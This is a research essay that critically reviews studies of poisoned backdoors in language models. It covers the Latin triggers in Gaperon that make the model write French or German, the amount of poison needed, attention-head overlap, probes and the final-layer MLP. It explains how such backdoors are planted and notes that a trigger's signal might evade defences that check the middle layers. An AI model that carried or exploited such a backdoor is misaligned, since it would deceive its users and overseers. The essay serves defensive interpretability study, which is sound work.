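Supporters of reuse could argue that a backdoor takes too little poisoned data for a model to build a new ability from it. The 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of their largest model's training text. The attack did not work with 100 documents.

But those documents taught the model to output gibberish, which takes hardly any ability. Neural networks are good at memorising rare strings, and a memorised rule such as "after this string, output noise" would explain the result as well as reuse would. So the figure of 250 shows that models learn triggers easily, but it is poor evidence for reuse.

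Language switching is better evidence of reuse. Souly and colleagues also continued the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with poisoned samples that switched from English to German, and again the number of poisoned samples mattered far more than their share of the data. Memorisation could explain how this model learned the trigger, but not easily how it continues a new English passage in German, because the poisoned samples did not contain the right continuation.

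A direct test of the third premise would vary the payload while keeping the trigger and the clean data fixed. One payload would be an ability the model already has, and the other would be an equally complex ability it lacks. If the premise is right, the second payload should need much more poisoned data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether the number of poisoned samples needed grows with the complexity of the behaviour.

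Apertus illustrates that a model must still learn to connect the trigger to an ability it already has. The poisoned conversations had German responses, and the released models presumably write German well, since Apertus is a multilingual family. But in early tests, Antoun and colleagues could not reliably trigger the switch to German, and they suspect that the models saw too few poisoned examples. The models saw 100 in all, counting repeats, the same number as in the failed attack by Souly and colleagues. The match may be a coincidence, since the payloads, models and training differ.

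### German in Gaperon

The French and German triggers in Gaperon make a natural comparison, because the team planted both with the same number of samples but German makes up less than 1% of the training text. If a backdoor needs an existing ability, the German backdoor should work less well than the French one.

In some ways, a backdoor does reuse abilities the model already has. Kulumba and colleagues could not interpret their noisy patching curves for the German trigger, and they suggest that the model's German is too weak for their methods to find the circuit. They consider this consistent with the view that the trigger needs existing competence in the target language. Antoun and colleagues tried to make the models write German by adding sparse features to their activations. This mostly failed, although adding one feature worked 93% of the time.

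But German is not noticeably harder to trigger than French. Their attack success rates are within two points of each other at every model size, which weakens the comparison as evidence for reuse. It doesn't refute reuse, though. Even a fraction of 1% of several trillion tokens is billions of tokens of German, so the model probably knows enough German for the trigger to use, and 25,600 samples may be enough to hide any difference in difficulty. The comparison would be more informative if the team had used a few hundred samples per trigger, or had included a language the model had barely seen.

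### Triggers as ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, doubt that backdoors are special for a different reason. They argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature of the data. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in an image dataset, which left them plausible and correctly labelled pictures of cats. A classifier trained on this dataset tended to label other things as cats when they wore a hat. An attacker may not even need to change the training data, because adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary classifier label it a tennis ball.

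*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) supports this with a broader search. It found that image models trained on clean data contain natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor.

Every defence therefore depends on some assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one more example that contains it changes the model's output on other examples that contain it. Their assumption fits well with a backdoor that needs only a few hundred documents.

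The argument by Khaddaj and colleagues removes one reason to expect a backdoor to be isolated, but gives little reason to expect it to reuse existing components. Applied to Gaperon, the argument would be that the Latin phrase is one more feature of text that predicts French, like a French title or a request for a translation. No label marks the phrase as an attack, so nothing in training should make the model treat it differently or develop components for backdoors in general. But this is a claim about the data, and the trigger could still have its own components, just as a classifier might have separate neurons for an ordinary feature like a tennis ball.

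### Recognising the trigger

The economy argument is weakest on the first stage of a backdoor. It explains why the model would not need to learn French twice, but before backdoor training nothing in the model connects "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" with French. Training has to add that connection, and the argument is little help in predicting what it looks like inside the network. Some reuse is possible even here, since a model must already join word fragments into words to read ordinary text.

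In the number experiment, Clarke and colleagues needed no examples of German to install the payload, but they needed about 500 poisoned lists, along with many clean ones for contrast, to install the trigger. When they trained the model on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, it never answered in German, even after as many training steps as they used for the full mixture.

They offer a simple regression model as an explanation. It has two inputs, one for the task (continuing a list of numbers) and one for the trigger. Poisoned examples contain both, so either could account for the German. A penalty for moving away from the original model favours the task, because the task is a much larger signal than one name. Clean examples have the task without the German, which shifts the credit to the name. In an ordinary chat that mentions the trigger, the model then shows this fraction of the behaviour:

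L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p and n are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set the penalties for relying on the task and on the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with p = 5,000:

- no clean examples: L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03
- 100,000 closely matched ones (q = 1): L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

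The measured rates were 0% and 72%. The model is only a sketch, and it doesn't explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes work without clean ones. Still, it shows a problem with using the second premise on its own. With only poisoned data, the change that was easiest to learn ignored the trigger. Which change is easiest depends on the rest of the training data, and recognising the trigger can be the hardest part to learn.

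The fact that reuse requires less learning also doesn't determine where the new connection joins the model's existing machinery. The trigger could activate the model's ordinary representation of French in an early layer, and the later layers would then work as they do for French text. Or the backdoor could be a split mechanism, which joins the ordinary machinery only near the output. The model avoids learning French again in both cases, so telling them apart requires measurements inside a backdoored model. For example, Lasnier and colleagues measured the overlap between trigger heads and language heads and found a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43.

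## What the overlap of attention heads shows

For each trigger in each Gaperon model, Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten attention heads that matter most when the trigger makes the model write French or German. They also listed the ten that matter most when the model writes that language because the preceding text is in it. The two lists share three to six heads, whereas they should share almost none if the backdoor had its own heads. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers use language components the model already had.

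Whether the overlap supports that conclusion depends on what else could make two such lists overlap.

### How they found the heads

The researchers took 1,000 English passages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using only pages released after Gaperon's training data ended. They split each passage after 20 to 100 words into a context and a continuation. The language model Qwen3-32B then translated both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

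To find the heads for the French trigger, they ran the model on an English context followed by the real trigger, and on the same context followed by one of the ten matched fake triggers. They then patched one head at a time from the real-trigger runs into a fake-trigger run and measured

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, head patched) − log p(y | fake trigger)

Here y is the first token of the French continuation. Suppose the model gives y a probability of 1.0% after the fake trigger, and patching one head raises it to 1.3%. Then Δ = ln 1.3 ≈ 0.26, which is near the top of the paper's plotting scale for the French trigger in the 8B model.

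Lasnier and colleagues patched in the head's average activation over all the real-trigger runs, rather than its activation from the same passage. Averaging mostly cancels what a head contributes about the topic of any one passage and leaves what it adds every time the trigger is present.

They found the language heads in the same way, but without a trigger:

| | Average activation from | Patched into | Score |
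|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger heads | English text, real trigger | English text, fake trigger | change in log p(y) |
| Language heads | French text | English text | change in log p(y) |

The token y is the first token of the French continuation in both rows. They did the same for German, and for the language heads they added Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger. In each case they ranked the heads by Δ and kept the top ten, a cut-off they describe as somewhat arbitrary, because at most ten stood out.

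### From Jaccard indices to numbers of heads

The Jaccard index divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. With ten heads on each list, this is

J = shared / (20 − shared)

so only eleven values are possible:

| Heads shared | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1 |

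The first version of the paper, *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (February 2026), gave an overlap between trigger heads and language heads of 0.18 to 0.66, or three to eight heads. The version revised for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, replaces these figures with 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six heads.

Three out of ten may not sound like much, but it is far more than luck would produce. The 8B model has 32 layers of 32 heads, so 1,024 in all. If someone drew two lists of ten at random, each head on the first list would have a 10 in 1,024 chance of being on the second, and the expected number of shared heads would be

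10 × 10 / 1,024 ≈ 0.1

The chance of exactly x shared heads follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement:

P(x) = C(10, x) × C(1,014, 10 − x) / C(1,024, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. By this formula three or more shared heads would turn up about once in 13,000 draws. The 1B model has only 512 heads, so coincidences are likelier there, but three or more would still turn up only about once in 1,700 draws. Lasnier and colleagues use the same test, and it rules out the possibility that the overlap is random noise.

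The French and German triggers share three of their top ten attention heads in the 1B model, five in the 8B and six in the 24B (Jaccard indices of 0.18, 0.33 and 0.43). In the 8B model, the shared heads include head 26 in layer 17 and head 17 in layer 27. The triggers are made of different Latin words, so these heads are unlikely to recognise particular words. Lasnier and colleagues suggest a common mechanism for processing triggers.

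That suggestion could support either side of the dispute. If the heads that the two triggers share are also language heads, they probably set the output language with or without a trigger, and the backdoor reuses them. If they are not language heads, the model may have developed components for triggers in general, which would be evidence that backdoors form separate circuits. Counting the heads that matter to both triggers and to ordinary text would help decide between these explanations.

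Ordinary languages share heads too. In the February version, any two of the four languages shared five to eight of their top ten heads in the 8B model. French overlapped least with the others, and Lasnier and colleagues suspect that the model developed some specialised heads for it because it was trained on so much French. Godey and colleagues report that French made up 24% to 39% of the training tokens, depending on the phase.

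Italian and Spanish serve as a control because they have no triggers. They rely on much the same heads, so the language heads are probably a normal part of the model rather than a by-product of the poisoning. A Gaperon model trained without any poison would be a better control, but none exists.

### Whether the shared heads write the same thing

A shared head can still carry two separate signals, like the invented head that wrote along e₁ for French text and along e₂ for the trigger. The revised version therefore also compares the directions of the heads' outputs for the trigger and for ordinary text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

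The similarities range from 0.13 to 0.80. Outputs for different languages had similarities near zero, so a head used for both French and German produces a different output for each.

The similarity of the heads' outputs is better evidence for reuse than the overlap itself, at least at the top of the range. If two outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.80, 64% of the squared length of one lies along the other, so the head is doing nearly the same thing in both cases. At 0.13, the figure is under 2%. Two random directions typically have an absolute similarity of about 0.09 in the 8B and 24B models, where each head works in 128 dimensions, and about 0.13 in the 1B model, where each works in 64. The lowest similarities are therefore hardly distinguishable from chance. Some shared heads seem to be reused in the full sense, while others may be more like the invented head.

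### The trigger forms early and the listed heads come late

In a third experiment, Lasnier and colleagues traced where in the network the trigger signal forms. They patched activations at one layer and one trigger token at a time, this time using activations from the same passage rather than an average. In most cases, the last trigger token carried the complete signal by 7.5% to 25% of the model's depth. This happened by 12.5% of the depth in the 8B model, or about layer 4 of 32, and within the first four to seven of 40 layers in the 24B model. Based on these layer counts, they suggest that recognition may take a roughly fixed number of layers regardless of the model's depth.

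The German trigger in the 1B model is an exception. Its signal first formed at the end of the first Latin word and reached the last token only around layer 12 of 16. The researchers suspect that an induction head, an attention head that copies information forward from earlier in the text, is responsible.

In the 8B model, however, most of the ten trigger heads are in the upper third of the network, long after recognition has finished. The list must therefore leave out most of the heads that recognise the trigger.

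The ranking is probably the reason. Kulumba and colleagues found that many early heads together recognise the French trigger in the 8B model, and that none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. Ranking heads by individual effect will miss a large group that each have a small effect, and favour late heads that act on the output more directly. The overlap is therefore evidence about the later part of the backdoor. It would look much the same whether the early heads were also used for ordinary text or only for the trigger.

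### Both searches reward the same output

A more serious problem is that both searches score a head by how much it raises the probability of the same French token. Any head near the output that promotes French words can score highly in both, whatever activates it.

Suppose a model's backdoor is separate for most of its path, with its own heads for recognising the trigger and its own direction for carrying the signal through the middle layers. In layer 27, the signal reaches five heads that prepare the model to write French. Ordinary French text reaches the same five heads by a completely different route. Both searches would find these five, and if the other five heads on each list were different, the Jaccard index would be 0.33. That is in the middle of the range that Lasnier and colleagues measured, even though this model fits the split mechanism exactly.

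This objection is inferred from how the searches work, and nobody has measured how much of the overlap it explains. But it does affect which views the result can distinguish. If the backdoor were fully isolated, with its own heads for producing French, we would expect almost no overlap, so the result is strong evidence against that view, which was already unlikely for Gaperon. The result doesn't distinguish reuse from a split mechanism, because we would expect overlap among late heads in both cases. Kulumba and colleagues, who describe something like a split mechanism, regard their findings about the last layer as confirming those of Lasnier and colleagues.

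The overlap alone does not support the conclusion that triggers form no new circuits, because a new circuit could carry the signal most of the way and still end in existing heads.

### What chance should mean here

The random baseline treats all 1,024 heads as equally likely to make either list, but heads with large effects on the output are concentrated at certain depths. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) used the weights of six language models to identify which heads perform each of 20 simple operations, such as turning a country into its capital. They found these heads mostly in the middle and upper layers, though they acknowledge that their method can miss early heads. If both of Lasnier and colleagues' lists draw disproportionately on late layers for similar reasons, we should expect some overlap even between unrelated behaviours.

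*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares the heads behind flattery and lying, controls for this. Besides the hypergeometric test, it runs a permutation test in which the shuffled lists keep the same number of heads in each layer as the real ones. It also requires a shared head to write in similar directions for both behaviours.

A rough calculation suggests that depth alone would not explain the Gaperon result. If both lists have one head in each of the same ten layers, each layer has a 1 in 32 chance of a match, and the expected number of shared heads is 10/32, or about 0.3. If both lists have two heads in each of the same five layers, the expected number is 5 × (2 × 2 / 32), or about 0.6. Both numbers are well above 0.1 but far below three.

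If both searches drew at random from the same pool of about 33 heads, they would share three on average. With a pool of about 17, they would share six. Such a small pool might exist if only a few dozen heads have much influence on which words come next. In Llama-3.2-3B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found three attention heads that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks it tested. One attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words in every task. The comparison is loose because those circuits had more than ten heads, but it shows that heads can be shared because they are useful for nearly any task.

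The overlap is also harder to interpret because heads in these models come in groups. Each layer of the Gaperon models has 32 heads but only eight sets of keys and values, the vectors a head uses to select tokens and copy information from them, so four heads share each set. Elhelo and Geva found that grouped heads in Llama-3.1 models often do the same job. If groups entered the lists together, one coincidence could add several shared heads at once. The effect is probably minor here, since the two shared heads that Lasnier and colleagues name are in different layers.

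Published comparisons of other behaviours give a better idea of what to expect. *K-MSHC* (2025) compared the heads that Google's Gemma-9B uses for grammar, arithmetic and word problems. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared the heads a model uses for the same task when prompted with an instruction and when prompted in another style. It found that 73% of the heads were the same, which would be a Jaccard index of about 0.57 if the lists were of equal length.

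| Comparison | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Grammar and arithmetic, strongest heads only | minimal |
| Grammar and arithmetic, moderate cut-off | about 0.09 |
| Grammar and arithmetic, weaker heads included | about 0.20 |
| Trigger and ordinary text, Gaperon | 0.18 to 0.43 |
| Same task, two prompting styles | about 0.57 |
| Two ordinary languages, Gaperon-8B (February version) | 0.33 to 0.66 |

Ten heads out of 1,024 is a strict cut-off, so the fairest comparison is probably with the first two rows. By that comparison, the trigger and ordinary text share more heads than unrelated tasks do, which favours Lasnier and colleagues, but fewer than two versions of the same task do. The models and methods differ, so these figures are only a rough guide.

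### The heads that are not shared

At a Jaccard index of 0.18, seven of the ten trigger heads are not language heads, and at 0.33, five are not. The shared heads are a majority only at the top of the range. Even if the three to six shared heads are evidence of reuse, they don't explain what the other four to seven trigger heads do.

The unshared heads might be the separate part of the backdoor, such as heads that carry the trigger's signal towards the output. But they could also result from how the overlap is measured. Lasnier and colleagues point out that the Jaccard index ignores the size of an effect, so a head that ranks tenth for the trigger and eleventh for French text counts as unshared. And if only six or seven heads stand out in a model, noise determines which heads fill the remaining places in the top ten, which lowers the overlap. Lasnier and colleagues describe the patching results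 for the French trigger in the 1B model as very noisy.

Different lists of heads also do not necessarily mean different mechanisms. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied how models reuse words from their prompts and found different heads for different kinds of relation between words. It attributed this partly to redundancy, since several components can do similar work and compensate for one another. It argued that the important question is whether the selected heads are functionally isolated. The heads in this study were not, because much of their effect carried over to other relations.

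Repeating each search on a second set of passages would show how much two lists of the same kind of head overlap, which is the most overlap to expect in any other comparison. If two searches for French heads had only seven out of ten heads in common, then six shared with the trigger would be close to complete overlap. Repeating the comparison with the top 5, 20 and 50 heads would show whether the result depends on the cut-off.

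### Removing the shared heads

Patching shows that a head carries relevant information, but not that the model needs it. The revised version adds the ablation that the February version left to future work. Removing the shared heads hurt German but barely affected French in the 8B and 24B models.

The German result supports reuse, but the French result casts doubt on it. If the model's French is almost unchanged without the shared heads, the model doesn't need them for French, and their presence on both lists is weaker evidence of reuse than it seemed.

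Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference to redundant pathways. The models were trained on a great deal of French and very little German, so they may have developed several ways of producing French and only one of producing German. When the shared heads are removed, other heads take over for French.

The patching results fit this explanation. In the 8B model, the scale for single heads runs to about 0.3 for the French trigger and 1 for the German one, and to 0.1 for ordinary French text and 0.4 for ordinary German text. If many heads contribute to French, each should have a smaller effect, as these figures suggest. But the difference could also arise because Δ measures proportional change, and a model that almost never writes German after an English passage has more room for a large proportional increase.

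Redundancy also makes the reuse claim harder to test. If the trigger still works without the shared heads, backup heads might be taking over, and these could be ordinary French heads or part of a separate route for the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues trace most of the French trigger's effect to the MLP in the last layer, so a third possibility is that attention heads in the upper layers matter little to it.

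One way to find out would be to remove more and more French heads while tracking both the trigger and ordinary French. If both depend on the same redundant set, they should fail at about the same point, but if the trigger has its own route, one should fail well before the other. Another test would be to remove the shared heads and repeat both searches. If the backups are shared, the new top ten heads for the trigger and for French text should overlap again.

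Such an experiment needs comparisons with other heads and other tasks, and Elhelo and Geva provide a model for it. They removed the heads for one operation, then removed equally many random heads instead, and also checked the effect of the first removal on unrelated operations. These are two of their results for Pythia 12B, an open language model:

| Operation | Accuracy, all heads | Without its own heads | Without random heads | Other operations, before and after |
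|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |

Removing the heads for comparatives also damaged other operations, so only the heads for capitals are specific to their operation. Without the last column, both sets would have looked equally specific. The heads behind the German result in Gaperon could also be less specific than they look, and testing whether removing them damages English or arithmetic would make the ablation much more informative. Elhelo and Geva also found that accuracy often fell less in Llama-3.1 models, on which the Gaperon team based the design of its 8B model, so the weak effect on French may partly reflect the architecture.

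### Controls that would separate reuse from a shared output

The most useful missing control is a list of heads for an unrelated behaviour, such as subject-verb agreement in English, found in the same models with the same averaging and cut-off. If three or more of these heads were also language heads, the trigger heads' overlap with the language heads would no longer be evidence of anything specific to language.

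A second control would produce French output without the trigger, by ending an English passage with a sentence saying that the rest is in French. Patching from these runs into runs with an uninformative sentence instead would identify the heads that respond to a request for French. If these heads overlapped with the language heads about as much as the trigger's heads do, the trigger would seem to act as another cue for French. A much larger overlap would suggest that the trigger relies more than a request does on heads outside the language heads.

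Both of these measures still count heads, and counts in the middle of the range are hard to interpret. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (*Have Faith in Faithfulness*, 2024) showed this with nine tasks in GPT-2 small, an early and much smaller language model. For every pair of tasks, at least about a quarter of the heads and MLPs in either circuit were in both (the Jaccard index). To test whether overlap meant a shared mechanism, they ran the circuit for one task on another, replacing all activations outside the circuit with activations from altered inputs.

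The circuits for naming a capital's country and naming an object's category had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61% of the model's performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on categories. A single overlap figure can't represent this asymmetry. Very high and very low overlaps did predict whether one circuit could perform the other's task, but moderate overlaps did not, and the trigger's overlap with ordinary French is moderate.

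The same method could work on Gaperon if the early layers ran normally, since a circuit for continuing French text would not be expected to include the heads that recognise Latin words. From some later layer onwards, only the French circuit's components would run on the triggered input, and all others would take their activations from a fake-trigger run. If the model still switched to French when this restriction began at layer 8, just after recognition, the backdoor would be using the ordinary French circuit for nearly everything after that point. If the model switched only when the restriction began close to layer 32, the trigger's signal would have to be travelling through components outside that circuit for most of the network.

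## The case for a private trigger path into shared output machinery

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger's signal through all 32 layers of Gaperon-8B, and their results are the best evidence for a private trigger path into shared output machinery. In their account, attention heads in the early layers combine the nine trigger tokens at the last position. The signal then crosses the middle layers in a form that does not look like French, and the MLP in the last layer turns it into French output. No one has yet tested at which layer the ordinary French circuit could take over from the trigger's own components.

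### The measure and its baseline

Their score is the logit difference D (French minus English), and a patch's recovery is the share of the lost D that it restores. The percentage therefore depends on how the researchers damage the trigger. These are the median values:

| Input | D |
|---|---|
| Trigger intact | 5.5 |
| Trigger tokens shuffled | −0.5 |
| No trigger | −0.7 |
| Trigger replaced by noise | −0.9 |
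| Trigger replaced by common English words | −2.4 |

Suppose patching one component raises D by 4. With noise as the baseline, the gap is 6.4, so the recovery is 4 / 6.4 ≈ 63%. With common words, the gap is 7.9, so the recovery is 4 / 7.9 ≈ 51%. A wider gap lowers the percentage, and common words produced the wider gap. Kulumba's team had worried about the opposite, that noise would widen the gap and inflate their percentages.

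D can also rise simply because a patch damages the model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such damage makes the output more uniform, which lowers the logits of whatever the model favoured before. If a patch made all logits equal, D would be zero, which would count as a recovery of 0.9 / 6.4 ≈ 14% from the noise baseline and 30% from the common-words baseline. A recovery of 60% must therefore involve a push towards French, but one of 10% might not.

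### Assembling the trigger

To find where the signal forms, Kulumba and colleagues copied the whole residual stream at the last position from a triggered run into a run with noise, one layer at a time. This restored almost nothing at the earliest layers, but recovery rose along an S-shaped curve between layers 3 and 7. When they instead copied the stream at all nine trigger positions, recovery was about 100% from layer 0. The trigger tokens therefore contain all the necessary information from the start, but attention heads have to combine it at the last position.

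This function seems to be spread across many heads. The team patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately, and the best one recovered 2% to 3%. The top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. With shuffled trigger tokens, all 128 effects were close to zero.

Shuffling the tokens breaks up the three words. Rearranging whole words does much less harm:

| Word order | Success rate |
|---|---|
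| Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat (original) | 98.9% |
| Nocturnus Magnificat Aurorum | 96.2% |
| Aurorum Nocturnus Magnificat | 96.6% |
| Aurorum Magnificat Nocturnus | 96.4% |
| Magnificat Nocturnus Aurorum | 96.4% |
| Magnificat Aurorum Nocturnus | 69.8% |

Kulumba's team infers that the heads first join the fragments of each word, which must be in the right order, and then add the three words together, which can be in any order. But a plain sum can't explain why full reversal does so much worse. The team suggests that full reversal puts the words in positions that don't suit the later heads. Another possibility is that some heads respond to pairs of words in their original order, since full reversal is the only order that reverses every pair.

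The claim that no head matters much is less certain than it looks, because the researchers mapped the heads using only noise. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that noise and word replacement pick out different heads as important. In GPT-2 small, restoring one group of heads fully repaired the model's answer after a word was replaced, but only about half repaired it after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the other components that the restored heads work with. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out a drawback of patching heads one at a time. If a later component needs input from two heads at once, restoring either one alone does nothing.

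The method of corruption can matter a lot, since recovery at layer 3 is 1% with noise but 47% with common words. If the trigger has almost half its effect by layer 3, the midpoint of the curve must come before layers 4 to 5, where Kulumba and colleagues say it falls regardless of the method. An earlier midpoint brings their result closer to that of Lasnier and colleagues, who used fake Latin triggers instead of noise and found the signal complete by about layer 4.

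This evidence doesn't establish that the early heads are private to the trigger. The shuffled control shows that their contribution depends on the order of the trigger's tokens, but the same heads could also be joining fragments of ordinary words in ordinary text. Testing this would require ablating the ten best heads and measuring the damage on text without the trigger.

### Crossing the middle layers

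Between the early heads and the last layer, most layers seem to leave the signal in the residual stream and change it very little. Patching the MLPs in layers 5 to 30 one at a time gave recoveries of −5% to −20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the negative values to a mismatch, since each patch puts one activation from a triggered run among activations from a damaged one, rather than to the MLPs suppressing French. The signal must still be present in these layers, because replacing the residual stream at the last position in any of them stops the switch.

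The language probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. For triggered prompts, the estimated probability of French was near zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and rose to about 1 only at the last layer. With shuffled tokens, this probability started near 0.5, fell below 0.1 by layer 4 and stayed there. Kulumba's team concludes that the trigger's signal is orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, so a defence that checks the middle layers for signs of French would miss it.

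"Orthogonal" is stronger than the evidence allows. The team also tried to measure the natural French direction by taking 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, subtracting the English activation from the French one in each pair, and averaging the results. If the model had one French direction, the differences should all point roughly the same way, but they did so only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29 the average was poorly defined, and the team acknowledges that the signal has no stable axis there to be orthogonal to. The team treats the patching experiments as its main evidence, but those do not measure angles. The claim about direction therefore rests on the probes, which the team trained on the same small number of sentence pairs.

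A probe computes a score s from the activation and converts it into a probability:

P(French) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose an English prompt has s = −6, which gives a probability of 0.2%, and the trigger raises s to −3. The probability is now 4.7%, which still looks like zero on a plot, although the trigger has moved the activation halfway to the boundary between the languages. Plotting s itself would show whether this happens in Gaperon.

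Sixty sentences are also very few for a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many different boundaries separate them perfectly, and a signal perpendicular to one boundary's direction may not be perpendicular to another's. Near-perpendicularity is expected by chance, since two random directions in a space of this size have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Even a truly orthogonal signal may be unrelated to the French direction rather than specially adapted to avoid detection.

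Perhaps the largest uncertainty is what the probes learned to detect. In their training sentences, the text so far and the next word were always in the same language, so a probe could have learned to detect the language of either. The two differ in a triggered prompt, where the text so far is English with three Latin words at the end and the next word will be French. A probe that had learned to detect the language of the text so far would correctly output "English", but this would not show how the model represents the language it is about to write.

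A simple control would be to run the same probes on English prompts that ask for a French translation. If the probes also classified these as English through layer 26, the trigger's signal would look much less unusual. Studies of models without backdoors suggest this could happen. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) decoded a prediction from every layer of Llama3-8B while it answered in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish or Chinese. Even when the model answered in the right language, English tokens dominated in the early and middle layers, and tokens in the target language overtook them only in the last few layers.

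Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, reached a similar result by patching the last position between translation prompts. In all three of their models, a default towards English appeared in the middle layers. The choice between closely related target languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian, came much later, at layer 24 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. But French in Gaperon may not behave this way, because in the model they studied most closely, the switch to widely used languages in Latin script took effect about as early as the switch to English. Gaperon's training data also contained far more French than usual.

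The probe result still rules out the simplest version of reuse, in which the trigger activates the model's representation of French text early on and the later layers process it as usual, because it shows that the trigger does not put the middle layers into the state that French text does. The trigger might still use whatever representation the model has for "write in French next". Nobody has compared the two.

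### The last MLP

Restoring the output of the layer 31 MLP recovered 62% of the effect, with a standard deviation of 8 points across 100 prompts. Using common words instead of noise changed this result by only about 3 points. Restoring the attention in layer 17 recovered the next-largest share, 22%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Kulumba and colleagues add these two shares to get 84% and attribute the remaining 16% to smaller contributions and interactions.

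However, the recoveries can't be added together as shares of a total. Including the 26 MLPs in layers 5 to 30, at −5% to −20% each, would lower the sum by at least 130 points. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, restoring a late component also restores the effects of all the earlier computation that feeds into it. If layer 17 acts partly through the last MLP, adding their recoveries counts that part twice.

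The figure for the last MLP is easier to interpret by itself, because only a rescaling step and the final matrix come after it. D is therefore roughly the sum of what the components have written to the stream. If the last MLP directly supplies 62% of the change in D, about 38% must already be in the stream before it, in a form that the final matrix converts into French. This calculation is rough because the rescaling is not linear, but it suggests that the signal doesn't stay hidden until the last MLP, contrary to what the three-stage account implies.

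A split mechanism also requires the last MLP to help produce ordinary French, which Kulumba and colleagues did not measure. They used natural French sentences only as a reference for the probes and directions, and never patched the last MLP on ordinary French text. Their main evidence that the two signals converge is that the probes classify triggered text as French at the last layer. However, we would expect the probes to classify any activation there as French if the model is about to output a French word, whichever components produced the activation.

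The indirect evidence for sharing is better. Without sharing, the trigger would need its own French vocabulary, which it could hardly have learned from the poisoned samples. Antoun and colleagues found that the features most associated with the French trigger after layer 31 mainly promote common French words, which they interpret as the model's ordinary state when writing French. Late MLPs also affect the choice of language in Llama3-8B, a similar model without a backdoor. Nie and colleagues found that the MLP neurons with the most influence at the points where this model switches to the wrong language were concentrated in the final layers. Switching off 100 selected neurons raised the share of lines in the right language from 36% to 78%.

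A direct test would patch the layer 31 MLP from a run on French text into a run on English text. If this also recovered around 60% of the difference, both behaviours would depend on the same MLP. Even that would be modest evidence, since circuits for unrelated tasks often share whole MLP layers. Each MLP in Llama3-8B has 14,336 neurons, and the trigger and ordinary French could use different ones. Nie's team's method could be used to rank the last MLP's neurons separately for triggered text and French text, which would show how far the top-ranked neurons overlap.

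### The bottleneck at the last position

Kulumba and colleagues also ran the patching in reverse, starting from a triggered run and replacing the stream at the last position in one layer with the stream from a damaged run. At every layer, this removed about 95% of the trigger's effect with common words and more than 100% with noise, meaning D fell below the damaged baseline. They conclude that the whole circuit passes through a single position and has no parallel route.

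The result in the late layers was almost inevitable, because replacing the last position's stream just before the output replaces the model's prediction, whether or not a backdoor produced it. The result in the first few layers is also unsurprising, because the last position holds the ninth trigger token, and replacing the stream there breaks the trigger before the heads have assembled it.

The middle layers are more informative. Replacing the stream at layer 10 leaves the other eight trigger tokens intact at their own positions. Attention heads then have another 20 or so layers in which to collect those tokens again, but they fail to do so, possibly because the trigger is incomplete without the ninth token.

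The experiment also shows only that the last position is necessary. Other positions could contribute something that works only in combination with it. Kulumba's team corrupted the other eight tokens and found little effect, but they did this only from layer 28 onwards, when any such contribution could already have reached the last position.

Another of their experiments hints at a contribution of this kind. They blocked attention to the trigger's positions, which mattered most at layers 0 and 17. Blocking only the late layers had no effect, but the French signal weakened as they extended the block back towards layer 17. If the signal were complete by layer 7, it would be odd for layer 17 to still need access to the trigger. However, the blocked positions include the trigger's last one, so layer 17 may be using the signal already assembled there rather than the earlier tokens. Blocking only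 the first eight positions would distinguish between these explanations.

### Fitting the two studies together

At first sight these results conflict with the head study. Lasnier and colleagues found that the most important trigger heads in the same model are mostly in the upper third of the network. Kulumba and colleagues found that most of the attention layers there contribute little. But the two teams measured different things:

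| | Lasnier and colleagues | Kulumba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged input | fake Latin trigger of the same length | noise, with some checks using common words |
| Patched activation | average over all triggered runs | from the same prompt |
| Score | log probability of the first token of a French continuation | French logits minus English logits |
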